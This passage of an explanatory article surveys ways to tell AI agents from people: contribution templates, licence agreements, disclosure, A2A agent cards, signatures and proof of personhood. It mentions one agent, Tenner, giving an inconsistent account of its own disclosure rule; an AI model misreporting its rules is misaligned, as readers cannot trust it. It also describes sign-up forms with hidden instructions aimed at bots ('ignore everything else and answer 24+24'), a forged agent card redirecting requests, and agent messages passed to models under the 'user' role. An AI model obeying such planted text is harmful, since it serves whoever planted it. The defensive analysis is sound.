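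AutoGPT also tells agents that it will close any pull request that doesn't follow its template. The maintainers built software to close these pull requests but found they didn't need to run it, because the warning alone made agents follow the template. Nicholas Tindle, one of the maintainers, now assumes that a contributor who departs from the template is probably a person, and responds more kindly. A person who follows the template carefully could therefore be treated less patiently than one who doesn't, and an agent that leaves a section blank could be mistaken for a person and treated more patiently.

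AutoGPT uses a signed contributor licence agreement, in which contributors accept the legal terms for their code, as stronger evidence that a person is involved. Signing requires a browser and a GitHub login on a separate website. If nobody signs within a week, AutoGPT closes the pull request with an invitation to sign and reopen it.

GitHub calls the agreement a "human detector", but it works mainly because few people let an agent use a browser logged in to their GitHub account. An agent with that access could probably sign. A signature also doesn't show that the person read the code, and many projects ask contributors to sign only once, so an agent can send later requests from the same account. The agreement does create a point at which someone has to notice what the agent is doing.

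### Disclosure in plain words

The simplest sign is a statement in the message that an AI wrote it. In one of the two emails that Schneier reprinted, an agent called Tenner introduced itself as an AI in the opening line. Tenner had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and it wrote that captchas, blocks on its IP address and rules about new accounts had all stopped it before it ever reached an identity check.

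Tenner complained that websites treated it the same whether or not it admitted to being an AI. "Declared and undeclared draw the same 403", it wrote, referring to the code for a refused request. If that is typical, an agent gains nothing by declaring itself. But Tenner's evidence comes from only twenty hours of attempts, and its account isn't fully consistent. It wrote that one of its three rules required it to declare itself in the first line of every post, but the rule it had listed only forbade claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked.

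The other email reported a survey of sign-up forms and mentioned only in its last paragraph that the sender was an autonomous AI agent. Anyone who stopped reading early or was forwarded only the findings would have missed this. A sender's claim to be an agent can also be false, as can a claim to be a person. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an agent, Schneier replied that this was possible, though both emails sounded like AI.

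A written notice has one advantage over a header, since an agent's software may leave headers out of the model's context. But the notice has to be in the message that is sent. The role descriptions that reduced echoing in the simulated hotel bookings would not count, because the software removed them before sending. A summary of the message can also omit the notice.

When nobody discloses AI use, readers judge by style. Farrell and Feng wrote *Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (2026) after a disagreement on a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Feng had used AI to express ideas in English, and Farrell recognised the style and stopped engaging. Farrell lists signs such as excessive praise, long blocks of text, replies that arrive too fast and a failure to ask what others mean. Farrell argues that a reader who can't tell whether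 a person is really taking part can only treat the messages as spam.

But Feng forms an opinion first, reviews the AI's draft and sends the email personally. Readers can't tell from style alone whether an email was written this way or by an agent on its own. The two recommend that senders explain how they use AI, and that readers feel free to ask about it without accusing anyone. They could not agree on whether it would be better if AI-assisted messages had no recognisable style.

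Some websites set traps for agents instead of relying on senders to be honest about what they are. According to the survey in the other email to Schneier, 257 sites in Lemmy, a network of discussion forums, required a written application, and eight of these included hidden or open instructions for machines in the form. The largest told bots to ignore everything else and answer 24+24. Another used invisible characters to tell applicants to list "safety" as an interest. These traps catch only agents that follow the instructions.

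### Agents that expect to meet agents

Agents can also contact each other outside channels built for people. Under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an agent publishes a description file called an agent card at a fixed address on its website. The card lists what the agent can do, where to send requests and how to log in. The traveller's agent could look for a card on the hotel's website before it writes an email. A card would show that it was dealing with software, but the lack of one would not prove that a person reads the inbox.

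A false card could send the traveller's agent to a thief. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address for requests. A signature can expose the change. The hotel's software formats the card in a standard order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same text, and signs it with a private key. The traveller's software formats the card it receives in the same way and checks the signature with the hotel's public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the card.

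According to AG2, a toolkit for building agents, an ordinary secure connection protects a card only on its way from the website, while the card's signature still works after someone has stored the card or passed it through a directory. But *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that signing is optional and that the client needs its own policy on whose signatures to accept. A thief can produce a valid signature with their own key. Ghumare likewise says that a signature protects the card's contents but doesn't establish whether the organisation behind the key deserves trust.

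A signed card also contains no information about the traveller, whose agent is making the request. That agent can identify itself by sending an access token, as in Ghumare's examples, but anyone who steals the token can use it. A signed request is harder to misuse. Under HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, the sender signs chosen parts of a web request with a private key, and the receiving website checks the signature with the public key. This shows that the holder of the private key sent those parts of the request, but not that the traveller agreed to pay €145.

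To prove that, the hotel would need evidence of what the traveller had authorised. *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026) proposes a chain of permissions. The traveller might let her assistant spend up to €150, and the assistant might pass the same limit or a lower one to a specialised booking agent. The hotel's software would check every link and refuse the chain if any agent had passed on more authority than it received. The software could then confirm the spending limit, although the traveller might not want the hotel to learn it while her agent was still haggling.

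Even a protocol for agents can use a label from chats with people. In Ghumare's sample requests, the message from the calling agent has the role "user". If the receiving software passes that label on to its model, the model receives the other agent's words where it learned to expect a message from someone it should help.

### Where the standards stand

A2A is the most developed of these efforts. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. More than 150 organisations support it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it. Version 1.0 is out, with software for six programming languages. Ghumare writes that A2A has no standard directory of agents, so each client needs either an agent's location or a directory of its own choice.

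The proposals for email and delegation are at a much earlier stage. They are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit and that expire after six months unless someone updates or replaces them. The Agent-of draft expires on 21 December 2026. A draft is not evidence that mail providers will adopt the idea, even when its authors work for one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out work on industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into the security and identity of agents. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on identity and authorisation by 2 April, and planned meetings with industry from April. It promised guidelines in the following months but gave no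 date for a standard.

NIST's paper on identity may be of little help in the Lisbon thread. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that the NIST paper proposes demonstrating identity and authorisation methods for agents "in enterprise settings", using products already on the market. A company that manages its own agents can issue their credentials and require every internal system to check them, but a small hotel can only enforce a requirement on a stranger's agent by refusing to answer it.

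### The signs compared

| Sign | Can the sender leave it out? | Can someone forge it? | Does it survive copying to another channel? | Does the receiver act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Submitted header | Yes | Yes, easily | No, if someone copies only the text | Often, by not replying |
| Agent-of header (proposed) | Yes | Difficult across domains, if the receiver checks | No, if someone copies only the text | Only with software that supports it |
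| Bot account | Yes, by using a person's account | Difficult without the account's credentials | No | Yes, some automations ignore bots |
| Commit trailer | Yes | Yes, anyone can type it | With the commit, but not with pasted code | Sometimes, as at AutoGPT |
| Contributor agreement | Not if the project enforces it | An agent with browser access could sign | No | Yes, AutoGPT closes unsigned requests |
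| Signed agent card | Yes | Not without a key the client trusts | Yes, if the whole card is intact | Only if the client checks it |
| Signed web request | Yes, unless the website requires it | Not without the key | No, it covers one request | Only if the website checks it |
| Plain words | Yes | Yes, and a person can pose as an agent | Yes, if the copy includes them | Depends on the reader |

A cryptographic signature can stop an agent from posing as a hotel, but it can't reveal an agent that signs nothing and writes like one of its guests. For an ordinary email, the best choice is probably a signed header together with a plain sentence at the top saying that an agent wrote the message. The sentence informs both people and models, and the header lets software stop a loop of automatic replies or find someone responsible, even if the model receiving the email ignores the sentence.

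A missing sign would help identify an agent only if everyone else had to provide one. If people had to prove they were human, the hotel could treat any sender without proof as a possible agent.

### Privacy and proof of a person

The objection is that this would end anonymous contact for people to expose machines. Someone who asks a clinic about an embarrassing illness, or sends a newspaper evidence against an employer, may have good reasons not to give a name. Even a rule that applies only to agents can expose their principals. For example, an Agent-of header gives the traveller's address to every hotel her agent asks for a price, including those she never books.

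One reply is to let an intermediary know who the principal is. AgentMail, which provides inboxes for agents, asks for a person's email address at sign-up and sends a one-time code to verify the agent's account. A hotel that received abusive messages could complain to the provider without knowing who the customer was, but the provider would still know and might have to tell a court. The code is weak evidence that a person is involved, since an agent that can read email sent to that address can enter the code itself.

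Another reply is selective disclosure, which lets someone prove one fact from a credential without showing the rest. An issuer signs a list of coded values, one for each fact. The traveller's agent reveals only the facts the hotel needs, such as that the traveller is an adult, along with the random numbers used to code them. The hotel's software recalculates the coded values and compares them with the signed list. If the agent showed the same list to more than one hotel, the hotels could use it to track the traveller, so the agent needs a new list for each hotel.

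*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026), since replaced by a newer draft, proposed using this method with A2A. *Hardware Email Attestation* (Drake, 2026) combines the method with evidence from the sender's hardware and suggests using it for both email and messages between agents. Such evidence can make it expensive to run thousands of fake senders, since each would need a device, but it doesn't rule out an agent, which can also run on a real computer.

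Proof of personhood confirms that a person is involved without revealing who. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The person's device can then prove that it holds a valid credential without showing which one. It can also create a separate pseudonym for each website, so a site can block someone who misbehaves but can't match its records with another site's.

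This answers much of the privacy objection, provided that people can choose between issuers and that those without official documents or a suitable device aren't shut out. But the hotel's agent still couldn't tell whether the traveller or her agent had written the email. She could let her agent use her credential, and the proof would be valid because there is a real person behind the request. The hotel would learn only that it was dealing with one real customer instead of a thousand invented ones.

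Requiring a fingerprint for every message would involve the traveller more in the exchange, but she could still approve each one without reading it. It would also remove much of the reason for having an agent.
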